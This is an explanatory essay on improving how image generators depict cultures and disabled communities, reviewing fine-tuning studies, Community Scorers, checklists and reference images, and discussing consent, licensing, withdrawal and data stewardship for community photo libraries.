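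The researchers recruited at least five people for each of China, India, Korea, Mexico and Nigeria, each of whom had lived in the country for at least five years. Each person supplied 20 to 30 pictures with captions, using their own photographs or links they found through Google. The resulting dataset, the Cross-Cultural Understanding Benchmark (CCUB), has between 134 (Mexico) and 189 (China) pictures for each of these countries, plus 151 from the United States. It covers nine categories, such as food, clothing and architecture, and includes modern as well as traditional examples. Some categories have few pictures; Korea has only six of utensils and tools. The contributors chose and described pictures for categories set by the researchers, and no organisation represented any of the countries.

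Fine-tuning on so few pictures can easily lead to overfitting, where a model copies its training examples instead of learning from them. When Liu and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning, prompts that repeated a training caption tended to produce something close to the original picture. Their method, Self-Contrastive Fine-Tuning (SCoFT), uses low-rank adaptation, which trains a small addition to the model, and adds three things:

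- A memorisation penalty discourages the model from tying one detailed caption to one picture. An automatic captioning model writes plainer captions for each photograph, and the penalty grows if the generator responds very differently to the detailed caption than to the plain ones.
- A perceptual comparison measures how far a generated picture differs from the photograph in high-level features such as objects, and largely ignores small differences in colour.
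- A contrast with the model's old habits pushes it away from what it would have drawn before.

For the contrast, the unmodified Stable Diffusion redraws each photograph's scene with the same layout. Let x be the picture from the model in training, x⁺ the real photograph and x⁻ the unmodified model's version. If d measures how different two pictures look, the training program tries to reduce

loss = max(d(x, x⁺) − λ d(x, x⁻) + m, 0)

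Here λ sets how much the bad example counts, and m is a safety margin. The loss falls as the new picture gets closer to the photograph and further from the old version. The good and bad examples share a layout, so they should differ mostly in cultural detail. The model generates the bad examples, so the community does not have to collect them. Training took about two and a half hours per country on a single graphics processor.

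Liu and colleagues then surveyed 51 people with at least five years' experience of one of the five countries. For each prompt, participants ranked four pictures from best (1) to worst (4) on four questions. The average ranks were:

| Version | Fit with description | Cultural representation | Stereotypes | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion | 3.09 | 3.07 | 2.98 | 3.07 |
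| Fine-tuned, with memorisation penalty | 2.57 | 2.56 | 2.66 | 2.59 |
| The same, plus perceptual comparison | 2.33 | 2.35 | 2.34 | 2.30 |
| The same, plus contrast with old pictures | 1.83 | 1.84 | 1.91 | 1.78 |

The full method came first in every country except India, where it came second. CLIPScore, the automatic measure of fit between picture and text, was higher for the unmodified model (0.813) than for the full method (0.799). A developer who relied on CLIPScore would have kept the unmodified model, even though people liked it least.

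This is good evidence that about 150 pictures can noticeably change how a model depicts a country when the prompt names it. It is weaker evidence that the community needs to choose the pictures, because the survey didn't include a model fine-tuned on 150 photographs picked by outsiders. Perhaps any decent photographs of modern Korea would have helped as much. The survey also ranked pictures only against each other, so the winning picture could still be a stereotype.

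The experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was much worse than current generators, and those probably have less room to improve. For prompts that name no country, such as "a photo of a person", Liu and colleagues show some pictures that are more varied but do not measure the change. They also fine-tuned a version on pictures of people with prostheses, the closest of their experiments to the disability libraries. The sample pictures improved, but people who use prostheses did not rate them.

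### Later projects, and the missing test

*Where Culture Fades* (2025) describes a more targeted approach, which finds the neurons in a generator that are most sensitive to culture and fine-tunes them. Accuracy on cultural terms that were not in the researchers' dataset rose by 20 points for one generator and 17 for another. This is encouraging for small communities, because no library of 400 photographs can include every object that matters. The result also suggests that fine-tuning can bring out knowledge the model already has, as well as add new knowledge.

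*Fanar 2.0* (2026) shows how a better-resourced institution does this work. Its developers, who build AI models for Arabic speakers, compared several generators and chose FLUX.1-schnell for its balance of quality and speed. They then used low-rank adaptation to train it on curated cultural datasets, starting with a separate version for each dataset to see what each contributed. They tried more than 60 training configurations. With one optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, the model often learned the new pictures faster but produced less consistent output. A charity could collect the photographs for such a project, but it would probably need an engineer to choose among those configurations.

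A simpler tool can remove part of that obstacle. *Beyond Bias* (Prasad, Singh and Simmons, 2026) describes nine workshops run by the company Gooey.AI and the cultural institute Goethe-Institut India, with over 200 participants. Artists without much technical expertise collected pictures together and used them to train small additions to the image generator Flux. When participants asked existing generators for Mughal miniatures, they often got a generic royal court with a symmetrical palace. With the workshops' tools, they made miniatures of women protesting in New Delhi and riding bicycles.

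Participants made more than 1,600 generation runs, but Prasad and colleagues report the participants' reflections rather than a measured comparison, so it is unclear how often the artists' versions were better or whether other people who know the art form would agree. The clearer benefit is that the artists could decide what to train on and reject the result. They still had to build on commercial models whose training data they could not inspect.

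None of these projects used a Community Library, and the later study that built on the libraries did not retrain a generator. So the Microsoft-led work does not show that a library can improve a generator, let alone one the public already uses.

A fair test would fine-tune one copy of a generator on a library and another copy on 400 photographs chosen by outsiders. Community members who had not worked on the library could then rate pictures from both copies without knowing which copy made each one. Some prompts, such as "a lawyer", should not name the community.

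### Training a Community Scorer

What the Microsoft-led team did build from the libraries was a set of judges. A Community Scorer is a model trained on one community's ratings to predict how that community would rate a new generated image. According to *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, the team started from the community lead's ratings of about 300 pictures, which three generators had made from the library's prompts. It then took two steps:

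1. The team used 70% of the ratings to fine-tune Phi-4-Multimodal, a fairly small Microsoft model that takes in pictures and text. Given a description of the community, a prompt and a picture, the model had to output the lead's score. The other 30% of the ratings served to select the best version.
2. For the final test, the team wrote 40 new prompts, such as "A blind person cooking", and generated pictures with the same three generators. The lead rated between 90 and 120 of them.

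The team measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. It looks at every pair of pictures and counts the pairs that the scorer and the lead put in the same order (C) and in the opposite order (D). If there are no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

A value of 1 means the order is the same throughout, and 0 is the value expected by chance. The table compares the scorers with some existing measures. LLaVAScore uses a multimodal model to rate how well a picture matches its prompt, and CAIRE estimates how relevant a picture is to a culture.

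| Measure | Vision impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| CAIRE | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LLaVAScore | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4 without the ratings | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Ignoring ties, the scorers put about 61%, 68% and 75% of the pairs in the same order as the lead, compared with between 51% and 57% for CLIPScore. Phi-4 did no better than chance before it was given the ratings, so it clearly learned from them. Performance levelled off at around 300 ratings. This is promising for small organisations, because 300 ratings are far less work than 400 photographs and the number does not depend on how many members an organisation has.

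The advantage over the best existing measures is less certain. The scorers beat LLaVAScore in all three communities, but no difference was statistically significant once the team corrected for three comparisons (p = 0.19, 0.08 and 0.03). For the Kenyan blindness organisation, CAIRE came even closer to the scorer's performance than LLaVAScore did. The team claims in its abstract that the scorers align "significantly better" with the community than other widely used metrics, which is more than these tests support. With only about 100 test pictures per community, a real but moderate advantage would be hard to detect.

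The scorer for the Kenyan blindness organisation also matches the lead's ratings much less closely than his own repeat ratings do. Its quadratic weighted kappa was 0.24, compared with 0.54 for his agreement with his earlier ratings. The team suggests that his community may have more varied preferences, but that would make the scorer less useful.

Another possible problem is that the training and test pictures came from the same three generators, which the team chose because they differ in quality. Part of a scorer's correlation could therefore come from detecting the weakest generator's style and giving those pictures low scores, without learning much about blind people in Kenya. Testing the scorers on pictures from a new generator would help show whether this happened. Developers would need such a test anyway, since generators change every few months.

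### Filtering the output

Filtering only requires separating acceptable pictures from unacceptable ones, which is easier than ranking them all. The team kept every picture the scorer rated at least 4, then compared the results with the lead's ratings, counting 4 and 5 as good and 1 and 2 as bad. Phi-4 without the ratings kept 95–100% of the bad pictures. The Community Scorers kept 20–50% of the bad pictures and 69–90% of the good ones. The reduction in bad pictures was statistically significant for all three communities.

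Suppose a generator produces 100 pictures, half of them good and half bad. Filtering would leave 35 to 45 of the good pictures and 10 to 25 of the bad ones. Bad pictures would then make up about a fifth to two fifths of what users see, instead of half. That is a substantial improvement for a few hours of computing, but users would still see bad pictures regularly.

The significance test compared the scorers only with the untrained Phi-4, so it does not show how much a filter based on LLaVAScore would have achieved. The team also warns that the scorers may be unreliable on the most offensive pictures, which the leads never rated. A developer would need a separate safety filter for those pictures.

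The team also did not measure variety. A filter that kept passing images of the same respectable classroom would do well on this test while leaving out much of the community.

The team suggests that developers could also use scorers to select training data or to reward a generator for better pictures during training. Either use would change the generator itself, but the study tested neither. Rewarding a generator is riskier than filtering because the generator learns to produce whatever scores highly. If the scorer fails to mark down badly drawn guide dogs, for example, the generator could learn to produce them.

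### Checklists written with communities

Johnson and colleagues drew up checklists after workshops in the UK and with people from two Indian states. Developers can use them to identify what is wrong with a picture, which a single score does not show. Each checklist covers one object and consists of yes-or-no requirements. A guide cane, for example, must be a long stick with white sections and a tip at the bottom, and must not have a crooked handle or candy-cane stripes. A picture passes only if it meets every requirement.

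Most of the requirements came from two concerns that all three communities shared. The object had to look as if it would work, and it had to be distinguishable from better-known objects. Blind participants objected to canes that looked like wooden walking sticks because walking sticks mostly belong to sighted people. For participants from Kerala, a saree without the white body and gold border was "just a saree".

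The researchers generated 50 pictures of each object with five models. A team member and GPT-4o each checked every picture against the list. The table's last column gives the agreement GPT-4o would have reached by rejecting every picture.

| Object | Passed by the human | Passed by GPT-4o | Agreement | Agreement from rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
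| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi, a board game | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam, a drum | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam, a racing boat | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o's 78–88% agreement with the human is weak evidence that it judges well, because most of the pictures were bad. For every object except the guide cane, a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the human at least as often as GPT-4o did. GPT-4o was also too lenient on five of the six objects. The human had rejected about three in four of the braille notetakers that it passed.

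The errors were concentrated in particular requirements. GPT-4o agreed with the human 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39% of the time on whether the braille cells were valid and 43% on the shape of the boat's stern. Many of the requirements it handled badly were highly important to participants. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may be better at judging shapes, but a developer should still run the same comparison with people before trusting a new model's judgments.

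Despite this weakness, the checklists were useful when people applied them. GPT Image-1 mostly failed on the drum because it added decorative patterns to the body, while the other four models left out the black disc on the drumhead. A developer could respond by, for example, collecting close-up photographs of drumheads.

Checklists seem to suit important objects and scorers seem to suit whole scenes, so using both would cover more than either does alone. A checklist can establish whether a braille notetaker could work, but it would need endless additions to describe a respectful classroom. A scorer can rate the whole scene but may miss a faulty device, particularly if the lead was willing to forgive one. Johnson and colleagues also warn that a community may not benefit immediately from taking part in such an evaluation, because better measurement does not oblige a developer to improve the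 model.

The low pass rates also show that a filter can do little when a generator rarely produces an acceptable picture. At the 8% rate for braille notetakers, a user with a perfect filter would have only a 57% chance (1 − 0.92^10) of getting an acceptable picture from ten independent attempts. For the racing boat, a perfect filter would have rejected all 50 attempts.

### Reference photographs and web search

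Many current generators accept pictures along with the prompt. Google's developer guide, *Nano Banana image generation*, lists a limit of 14 reference images per request. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2), ten of them can show objects and four can show people or other characters. A charity could attach photographs of a braille notetaker to give the generator information that its training data lacked.

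The generator can also look for references itself. In February, Fortin and Alessio (2026) announced in *Build with Nano Banana 2, our best image generation and editing model* that the model could use pictures from a web search. The earlier Nano Banana Pro could already look up text, according to The Decoder's *Google explains the differences between its three Nano Banana image generation models*. A later edition of Google's *Nano Banana image generation* recommends the newer Nano Banana 2.1 for new projects, and that model also uses Google Search.

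Some evidence suggests that one or two photographs can make generated images more accurate. In *SAVIER*, Thai, Khong and Le (2026) wrote 50 prompts, each naming one Vietnamese subject, such as water puppetry or a Cham tower. They listed the visible features each picture should have, and an AI model judged how many were present. When the prompts included a written description of the subject, images from the generator SDXL had 56% of the weighted features. Adding up to two photographs raised this to 72%. For FLUX.1-dev, a single photograph raised the figure from 59% to 65%.

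Thai and colleagues had also built a more elaborate system in which an AI model inspects the first picture, compares it with written sources and revises the prompt. It scored 70% with SDXL and 67% with FLUX, so the photographs accounted for most or all of the gain. Some pictures got worse. In one FLUX picture, the phin (a Vietnamese coffee filter) disappeared and the score fell from 75 to 25. Nobody asked Vietnamese people to judge the results, and the automatic scorer may have had the same trouble with shapes as GPT-4o.

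A reference image helps only if it shows the right thing. In *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that search the web for references before a generator draws the picture. They wrote 500 prompts about things that had just appeared in the news, such as a football club's new kit, and kept only cases where at least half of the image search results showed something else. The best system based on an existing frontier model, GPT-6 Astra, found a correct reference for 51.5% of the prompts. A small model they trained for the task reached 67.2%.

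None of these deliberately difficult prompts was designed to test how a community is depicted, but small communities would recognise some of the difficulties. Just as a search for a new shirt returns last season's, a search for people with dwarfism could return mythical dwarves. Good photographs may also show the object among many others, which can cause errors in the generated image. Li and colleagues' agent therefore checks candidate pictures against written sources and against each other, then crops out everything except the object.

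A Community Library could do much of this work in advance. The community has approved its photographs, and the boxes that the leads drew around important objects could serve as crops. It would also avoid the stereotypes that dominate online pictures of blind people. But the developer would have to connect the library to the generator, or users would have to know about it and attach the pictures themselves.

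References can also spoil a picture in three ways listed in *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026): they can distort its spatial arrangement, blend identities, or impose their own style. Blended identities are the most serious risk for a community, because a generated picture of "a blind teacher" might reproduce the face of the member in the reference photograph. References that show only objects would avoid this, but they would not help people with dwarfism, who want the model to draw their bodies correctly.

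For rare objects that a user mentions by name, training data therefore matters less than it did. If a generator can find and copy a good photograph of a braille notetaker, the community may not need to supply hundreds of photographs for training. The generator must still be able to draw what the photograph shows, and it relies on training for everything the photograph does not show, such as how a blind person holds the device.

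References help least with the pictures that most people request. A request for "a lawyer" or "a family at dinner" doesn't lead the system to look up references for blind people or people with dwarfism, so those pictures will still depend on the model's training and the developer's settings.

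## Consent, refusal and control after release

Some communities have good reasons to keep their pictures from AI developers, even if image generators then keep depicting them badly. Ghosh and colleagues note that many transgender people fear hate crimes and legal trouble if their gender is on record. For them, a caption can be more dangerous than a photograph. Dwarfism is usually visible in a photograph, but a transgender man may look like any other man unless a caption identifies him as transgender. Laws can also change after a dataset's release, so a caption that is harmless today could later be used as evidence against someone.

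People with visible differences face other risks. In *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) studied how the three disability organisations in the Microsoft project might control the use of their photographs. They warn that collecting more data about disability can lead to more surveillance. A label that gives a person's age, race and type of dwarfism helps a generator draw varied people, but it would also help someone use cameras to pick out people with dwarfism in a crowd.

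A community may also refuse because it expects to get nothing in return. Ghosh and colleagues call such one-sided collection "epistemic extractivism". Consent does not prevent it, since people can agree to a bad deal.

### Fake people with real disabilities

People already commonly use AI to fake disabilities online, the misuse that worries disability organisations most. In March 2025, 404 Media's *People Are Using AI to Create Influencers With Down Syndrome* described a network of Instagram accounts that stole videos from real people and used AI to alter their faces so they appeared to have Down syndrome. The accounts sent viewers to sites that sold sexual content. CBS News' *Why people are using AI to fake disabilities like Down syndrome online* identified more than 30 accounts impersonating people with Down syndrome on Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. One had over 130,000 followers, and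 its owner admitted to making "good money". By comparison, Alex Bolden, an advocate with Down syndrome, had spent years building a following of 24,000.

According to Capital Business' *Instagram investigating AI profiles 'fetishising' disabled people* (2026), the BBC found dozens of profiles in February 2026 showing AI-generated women with missing limbs, scars or wheelchairs, often in sexualised poses. One profile of supposed conjoined twins gained about 400,000 followers within three months. The disability charity Scope said such images are "built from real disabled people's images, often without consent".

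A Community Library probably wouldn't have made much difference to these cases. The people behind the accounts could alter stolen videos with face-swapping tools, so they didn't need a charity's 400 photographs. But better training data could make the fakes harder to recognise. NDTV's *Now AI Being Used To Make 'Fetishised' Images Of Women With Disabilities* mentions an AI-generated woman with albinism who drives without glasses, although many people with albinism have poor eyesight. Someone who knows the condition might notice the mistake. A library that made generated images of life with albinism more accurate would help teachers and journalists, but it would also remove a clue that people can use to spot impostors.

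If the labelled photographs are released openly, anyone could download them and use them to fine-tune a generator for sexual images. A developer who receives them under a private contract is at least identifiable.

A community that refuses to contribute images can still be misrepresented by image generators. Amy Gaeta, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told the BBC that AI tools sometimes produce hypersexualised images of disabled people when the prompt doesn't ask for them. She blames the training data. If she is right, a community that withholds respectful pictures leaves generators to learn from less respectful ones.

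If the group refuses to take part, bad depictions continue to harm everyone in it a little, including people who have never heard of the dataset, whereas the risks of taking part fall mainly on the members whose faces are in the photographs.

### Whether one member can decide for the rest

When a woman with dwarfism donates her portrait, her decision affects other people with dwarfism, because an image generator may use what it learns from her body to draw people like them. Choksi and colleagues cite the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, who argues for this reason that the law should treat data as a matter of relationships as well as individual rights. Individual consent alone therefore seems too weak, since the others never agreed.

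Giving every member a veto over the whole project would go too far in the other direction. Suppose each of an organisation's 600 members independently has a 1% chance of objecting. The chance that nobody objects is

0.99^600 ≈ 0.002

or about one in 400. Almost no community could ever take part, and the largest ones would have the least chance.

Thieme and colleagues describe more practical rules that the organisations worked out for particular kinds of picture. The lead of the Kenyan blindness organisation asked members whether the owner of a group photograph could consent for everyone in it. They decided to leave out pictures that showed strangers and to ask people they knew, such as relatives, for consent. This protects everyone in the picture, but markets and buses are full of strangers, so a library that follows the rule will show blind people with their families and colleagues more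 easily than out in public.

Children can't give full consent themselves. The Kenyan lead took photographs in schools he already knew and obtained the guardians' approval. The US dwarfism organisation avoided asking guardians by having adult members donate pictures from their own childhood. This is attractive because the person who agrees is the person in the picture and is old enough to understand the risks. But the photographs show the clothes, classrooms and equipment of an earlier time, and they may include siblings or classmates who also have a right to be asked. Where a guardian has agreed on a child's behalf, the organisation could ask for the child's own consent when she grows up, although by then a model may already have been trained on her picture.

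The Kenyan short-stature organisation usually asks members for consent to share their data, for example for a job or training opportunity, in a large WhatsApp group where everyone can see the replies. Choksi and colleagues interpret this as a sign of trust and openness, but it also means that members who don't want to consent must either refuse in front of the others or stay silent and hope nobody notices. Private replies would be safer for photographs that may be used to train AI.

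Each person keeps a veto over pictures of herself, but the members together could decide whether to build a library and set limits on it, such as no pictures of children or no medical labels. A bare majority is a weak basis for a decision that nobody can fully reverse, so an organisation might require a two-thirds majority.

Leaders may be reluctant to hold such a debate. When the US organisation expressed support for Black Lives Matter, some members protested, and the resulting complaints led to members being put on probation and a supplier being cut off. Five years later, some of those members were only beginning to return. Choksi and colleagues think experiences like this affect how openly leaders discuss other sensitive subjects, including AI. The US organisation's board votes on major outside projects.

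A community member who is outvoted can keep her own photos out of the dataset, but it may still include photos of people who look like her. If the community shares a rare condition, strangers could mistake a generated image of a woman with that condition for her. No consent procedure can prevent this, which is a reason to give weight to a minority's objections even when they cannot block the project.

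### A licence built from modules

A licence is a set of permissions from a copyright owner, with conditions attached. Choksi and colleagues wanted to know whether the organisations could use one to express what they would and would not accept.

The researchers first interviewed each organisation's lead for about 90 minutes. Past problems had shaped how the organisations handled data. A contractor had once directly contacted the families of children the Kenyan blindness organisation works with, which confused the parents. The organisation now requires training on the rights of children and disabled people.

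All three leads then attended a 90-minute webinar on copyright and open data. One exercise asked them to imagine their dataset as a lending library and write its rules, including penalties for misuse. Finally, each lead spent an hour with a researcher and a worksheet. The lead chose one of two standard licences from the non-profit Creative Commons as a base:

- CC0 gives up the owner's rights, so anyone can use the work for any purpose without credit.
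- CC BY-SA lets anyone copy, change and sell the work, but they must give credit and release any adapted version under the same licence.

Each lead then added or rewrote clauses in five modules: credit, allowed uses, restrictions, sharing of adapted versions, and community values. All three leads chose CC BY-SA because they associated its conditions with ownership and control. Their other choices differed a good deal.

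| Organisation | Main permissions | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Vision impairment, Kenya | AI training and evaluation, research, accessibility, socially beneficial products | No remixing or modification, defamation, pornography, surveillance or use without credit |
| Short stature, Kenya | Media, research, education and AI development, with commercial use under consideration | No defamation, pornography, surveillance, stigmatising content, discriminatory profiling or re-identification |
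| Dwarfism, US | Fair inclusion in depictions of disability and diversity | No use in media, by for-profit organisations, or in the pharmaceutical and entertainment sectors |

The modules let the US organisation write bans that no standard licence contains. It had long refused requests to use members' pictures to market treatments for dwarfism, and it wrote in its licence that "we do not wish to be altered or changed". Its entertainment ban covers wrestling, circus performances and costumed characters. A general ban on commercial use would not distinguish between a drug company and a maker of step stools.

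Some of the other clauses may defeat their own purpose. If the US licence excludes for-profit organisations, it excludes most of the companies whose generators the public uses, including Microsoft. The Kenyan blindness organisation permits AI training but forbids modification, although developers routinely crop, resize and recaption pictures before training. The Kenyan short-stature organisation requires every use to support values such as disability justice and equity, and a textbook publisher might not know how to prove that its use does. Choksi and colleagues publish only extracts, to protect confidential discussions, so unpublished clauses may settle some of these points.

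The Kenyan blindness lead at first struggled to distinguish copying, sharing, remixing and modifying, and the US lead was afraid to "lead my community astray". All three leads agreed afterwards that the process had improved their understanding. However, the researcher who led the webinar also helped to design the worksheet, and Choksi and colleagues accept that the team may have influenced the choices. Two and a half hours of teaching and drafting is a good start, but each organisation would still need a lawyer before relying on the result.

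### Open release came first

The licence exercise also came late, after the organisations had signed contracts to join the project that called for them to release the finished dataset openly. The worksheet described the task as writing an open-source licence, and both of its base licences allow anyone to obtain the work. The leads could set the conditions of release, but the worksheet had no box for keeping the pictures private.

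Microsoft, however, says in its own account of the project that the organisation owns its library and decides whether and how to share it, including on platforms such as Hugging Face. Both accounts can be true if Microsoft does not enforce the release clause. Even so, a small charity that has accepted payment for three months' work may find it awkward to refuse publication at the end. It would be better to discuss the licence before anyone signs the contract, and to pay for the library whether or not the organisation publishes it.

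The second difficulty is that a licence with changed terms is no longer a Creative Commons licence and cannot use that name. Creative Commons' *4.2 Things to Consider after CC Licensing* sets out this rule, which also covers restrictions in a separate agreement. Creative Commons' *Modifying the CC licenses* extends the same policy to CC0, so choosing the other base would not have helped. The organisations can still keep their bans on pornography or drug marketing, but they need to publish them as their own licences.

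If a hosting site lists the US library as CC BY-SA, a company could reasonably believe that it may use the pictures commercially, because that licence permits it. But the same page bans commercial use further down, and a court might have to decide which term applies.

A custom licence also has practical drawbacks. Creative Commons' *What if I want to add some conditions* explains that nobody can mix work under such a licence with other Creative Commons material. Developers who combine hundreds of datasets prefer terms they already know. Paying a lawyer to read an unusual licence may be worthwhile for ten million pictures but hardly for 400, so small communities could lose the most by asking for special terms.

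Creative Commons has standard licences that forbid commercial use, the sharing of adapted versions, or both. A licence that forbids both would match some of the organisations' wishes better than CC BY-SA does, but the worksheet did not offer any of these. None of them specifically mentions surveillance or circus acts, so an organisation that wants terms covering those exact uses has to give up the familiarity of a standard licence.

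### Enforcement and the law

The Kenyan blindness lead asked whether the terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that people would respect them, and whether the organisation or Hugging Face would check. The US lead was somewhat reassured by the belief that Hugging Face's users are familiar with licences and are not "the average person off the street". That may be true of most of them, but people who run fake accounts are unlikely to read licences. An organisation would also have trouble proving that a company had trained on its 400 pictures, and it might have to sue in another country.

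Even for honest users, a copyright licence matters only where they need the owner's permission. In the European Union, the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has reserved the right. Universities and other research organisations can do this for scientific research even if the owner objects, and a contract cannot take that right away. The US organisation's ban on medical research may therefore have little force against a European university. US courts have not settled when training on copyright works is fair use, which needs no permission.

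Privacy law protects the person in the picture, whoever owns the copyright. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data about health, ethnic origin and sexual orientation, and explicit consent is one of the few grounds for using such data. Kenya's Data Protection Act also treats health and ethnic origin as sensitive, and it requires a parent's or guardian's consent for data about a child. A photograph with the caption "a blind schoolgirl in Nairobi" would probably fall under both Kenyan rules, and an organisation's licence cannot replace her consent or her guardian's.

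Privacy and copyright law don't cover the fake influencers well. A generated image of a woman with Down syndrome who resembles nobody in particular violates no real person's privacy, and it may not copy any photograph. The image insults people with Down syndrome as a group, but no individual member has an obvious legal claim.

The remedy then depends mostly on the platforms. Britain's Online Safety Act requires them to apply their own rules consistently, including rules against mocking people for a disability. The platforms removed the accounts that CBS News reported to them, but many others stayed up. In June 2026, Hill reported in *TikTok And Instagram Nix AI-Influencers That Cosplay Black Women* that the two platforms were taking steps against AI influencers who appear to use Black women's content without consent. Removal after a complaint helps groups that can attract a broadcaster's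 attention, which an organisation with 600 members may not be able to do.

Gated access would give an organisation more control than a licence alone, because each user would have to give a name, state a purpose and accept a contract before downloading anything. The US lead explored this idea during her session. A contract can bind a user even where copyright law requires no permission, with exceptions such as the EU's rule for researchers. Gating would not stop someone determined to lie, but it would leave a record of who had the pictures.

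### What withdrawal can undo

Microsoft says that the organisations collected the images with consent and can later remove a person's data if she asks. This took work on contracts and internal processes and is rare in AI. The effect of removal depends on how widely the image has already been shared.

Before release, withdrawal can be almost complete because the organisation deletes the photograph and its description. If the lead has already rated AI pictures based on that description, some trace of the photograph may remain in a Community Scorer, but nobody could recognise a person from it.

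After an open release, the organisation can delete only its own copies and ask others to do the same. *Can You Revoke a Creative Commons License?* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2022) explains that Creative Commons licences are irrevocable, although an owner may stop distributing a work at any time. People who already have a copy keep their permission under copyright. The person in the picture may still have rights under privacy law, but to enforce them she would first have to find everyone who downloaded the picture.

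Deleting a picture's file does not change a model that has already trained on it. Training spreads the picture's influence over millions or billions of weights, mixed with the influence of every other picture, so no separate part of the model can be deleted to remove it. The only sure method is to train again without the picture. This is realistic for a small addition to a generator, since Liu and colleagues trained theirs in about two and a half hours, but developers are unlikely to repeat pre-training on a billion pictures to remove one. Approximate methods, known as machine unlearning, adjust a finished model so that it behaves more as if it had never been trained on certain examples, but it is hard to show that none of their influence remains.

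How much this matters depends on what the model learned from her photograph. If it was one of 400 and only helped the model draw braille devices, leaving its influence in place does her little harm. If the model has memorised the picture and can reproduce her face, the harm is serious, and the developer should retrain the model or take it offline.

Under the EU's GDPR, people may withdraw consent at any time, but this does not make earlier use of their data unlawful. The European Data Protection Board, a body of national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Regulators have to judge each case, partly by how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from the model.

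An organisation could make withdrawal more useful by requiring developers to check a current list of removed pictures before each new training run. It should also tell contributors plainly, before they agree, that they can take a picture back completely until the first release and only partly after that. Some people will decline when they hear this, but that is better than having them agree because they wrongly think they can fully undo it later.

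### Trusts, cooperatives and Indigenous data sovereignty

A licence's terms are fixed at release, but some later requests will be ones nobody foresaw. Data stewardship means managing data on behalf of the people it concerns, under rules they help to set. It can also take the form of a permanent body that answers such requests. Choksi and colleagues discuss two kinds. In a data trust, a trustee holds the data and must act in the beneficiaries' best interests. In a data cooperative, members pool their data and decide together who may use it and how to share the benefits.

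Suppose a company wants to use the US dwarfism library to design car seats. The licence seems to forbid this because the company makes a profit. A trustee could consider whether people with dwarfism would benefit and then approve the use with conditions. A cooperative could put the request to a vote. The trustee would probably be faster and might know more law, while the cooperative lets members make the decision.

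Both bodies need money, legal support and people with time. According to research cited by Choksi and colleagues, people also cannot transfer some GDPR rights, such as the right to erasure, to a trustee. In South Africa, where data protection authorities are short of resources, communities often rely on customary procedures, and a trust might strengthen existing inequalities. Even the large US organisation has trouble controlling its own data. Its conference committee moved registration records to a system the board cannot access. Choksi and colleagues therefore defend the licence as something a small organisation can manage now, not as the best solution.

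Several small organisations could share one trust. A single charity with 400 pictures can hardly afford a lawyer or someone to watch for misuse, but twenty such charities together might, and a developer would have more reason to negotiate with a body that held 8,000 pictures. Singh, in *Connected Conversation*, reports a related argument by Matt Prewitt of the RadicalxChange Foundation, who compares such bodies to trade unions. No union represents all its members perfectly, but workers without one are in a weaker position. However, a shared trust would add another layer of representatives and more room for elite capture, so each organisation should keep the right to leave and take its pictures.

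Indigenous peoples claim stronger rights over data than either model provides. Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that a people has the right to govern data about its members, lands and culture. The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, summarise it as collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They are a response to the open-data movement, which aims to make data easy to find and reuse but pays less attention to who benefits.

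Many Indigenous peoples governed themselves before the states that now surround them existed. Their claim to authority over data follows from that history, so it does not depend on a contract or on who took the photograph. A disability charity cannot make the same claim, because people choose to join it and it has no history of self-government. It can still follow the order of the CARE principles, which put collective benefit and authority before release, whereas the contracts in the disability project dealt with release first.

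One project has tried to put this kind of control into practice without releasing a dataset. *Artificial Intelligence and Indigenous (Self-)Representation* (Rauh, Pitman and De Berduccy, 2025) describes work with 18 members of Indigenous communities in Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile and Peru. In 2023, the participants tried the image generator Midjourney and found its pictures stereotypical and inaccurate, but they liked being able to direct how images of themselves were made. The team then built offline generators that participants can train on their own textile patterns, clothing and faces. The participants have shown some of the results in public exhibitions.

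Because the system is self-contained, the training pictures do not have to go to a technology company or a public website. Participants can also stop using a model they dislike, which is a more complete withdrawal than any licence offers. But the project had practical problems. Computers are designed for one user with one password, which does not suit shared cultural material. Internet connections were slow, and some participants had to judge images on small phones with broken screens. Rauh and colleagues describe the method and the participants' reactions but do not measure whether the pictures improved.

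The drawback of this control is that it leaves other image generators unchanged. A student in another country who asks a commercial generator for a picture of an Andean weaver will still get an image based on what the generator learned from the web. The offline system is also built on Stable Diffusion, so it still depends on pictures of people who were never asked for permission.
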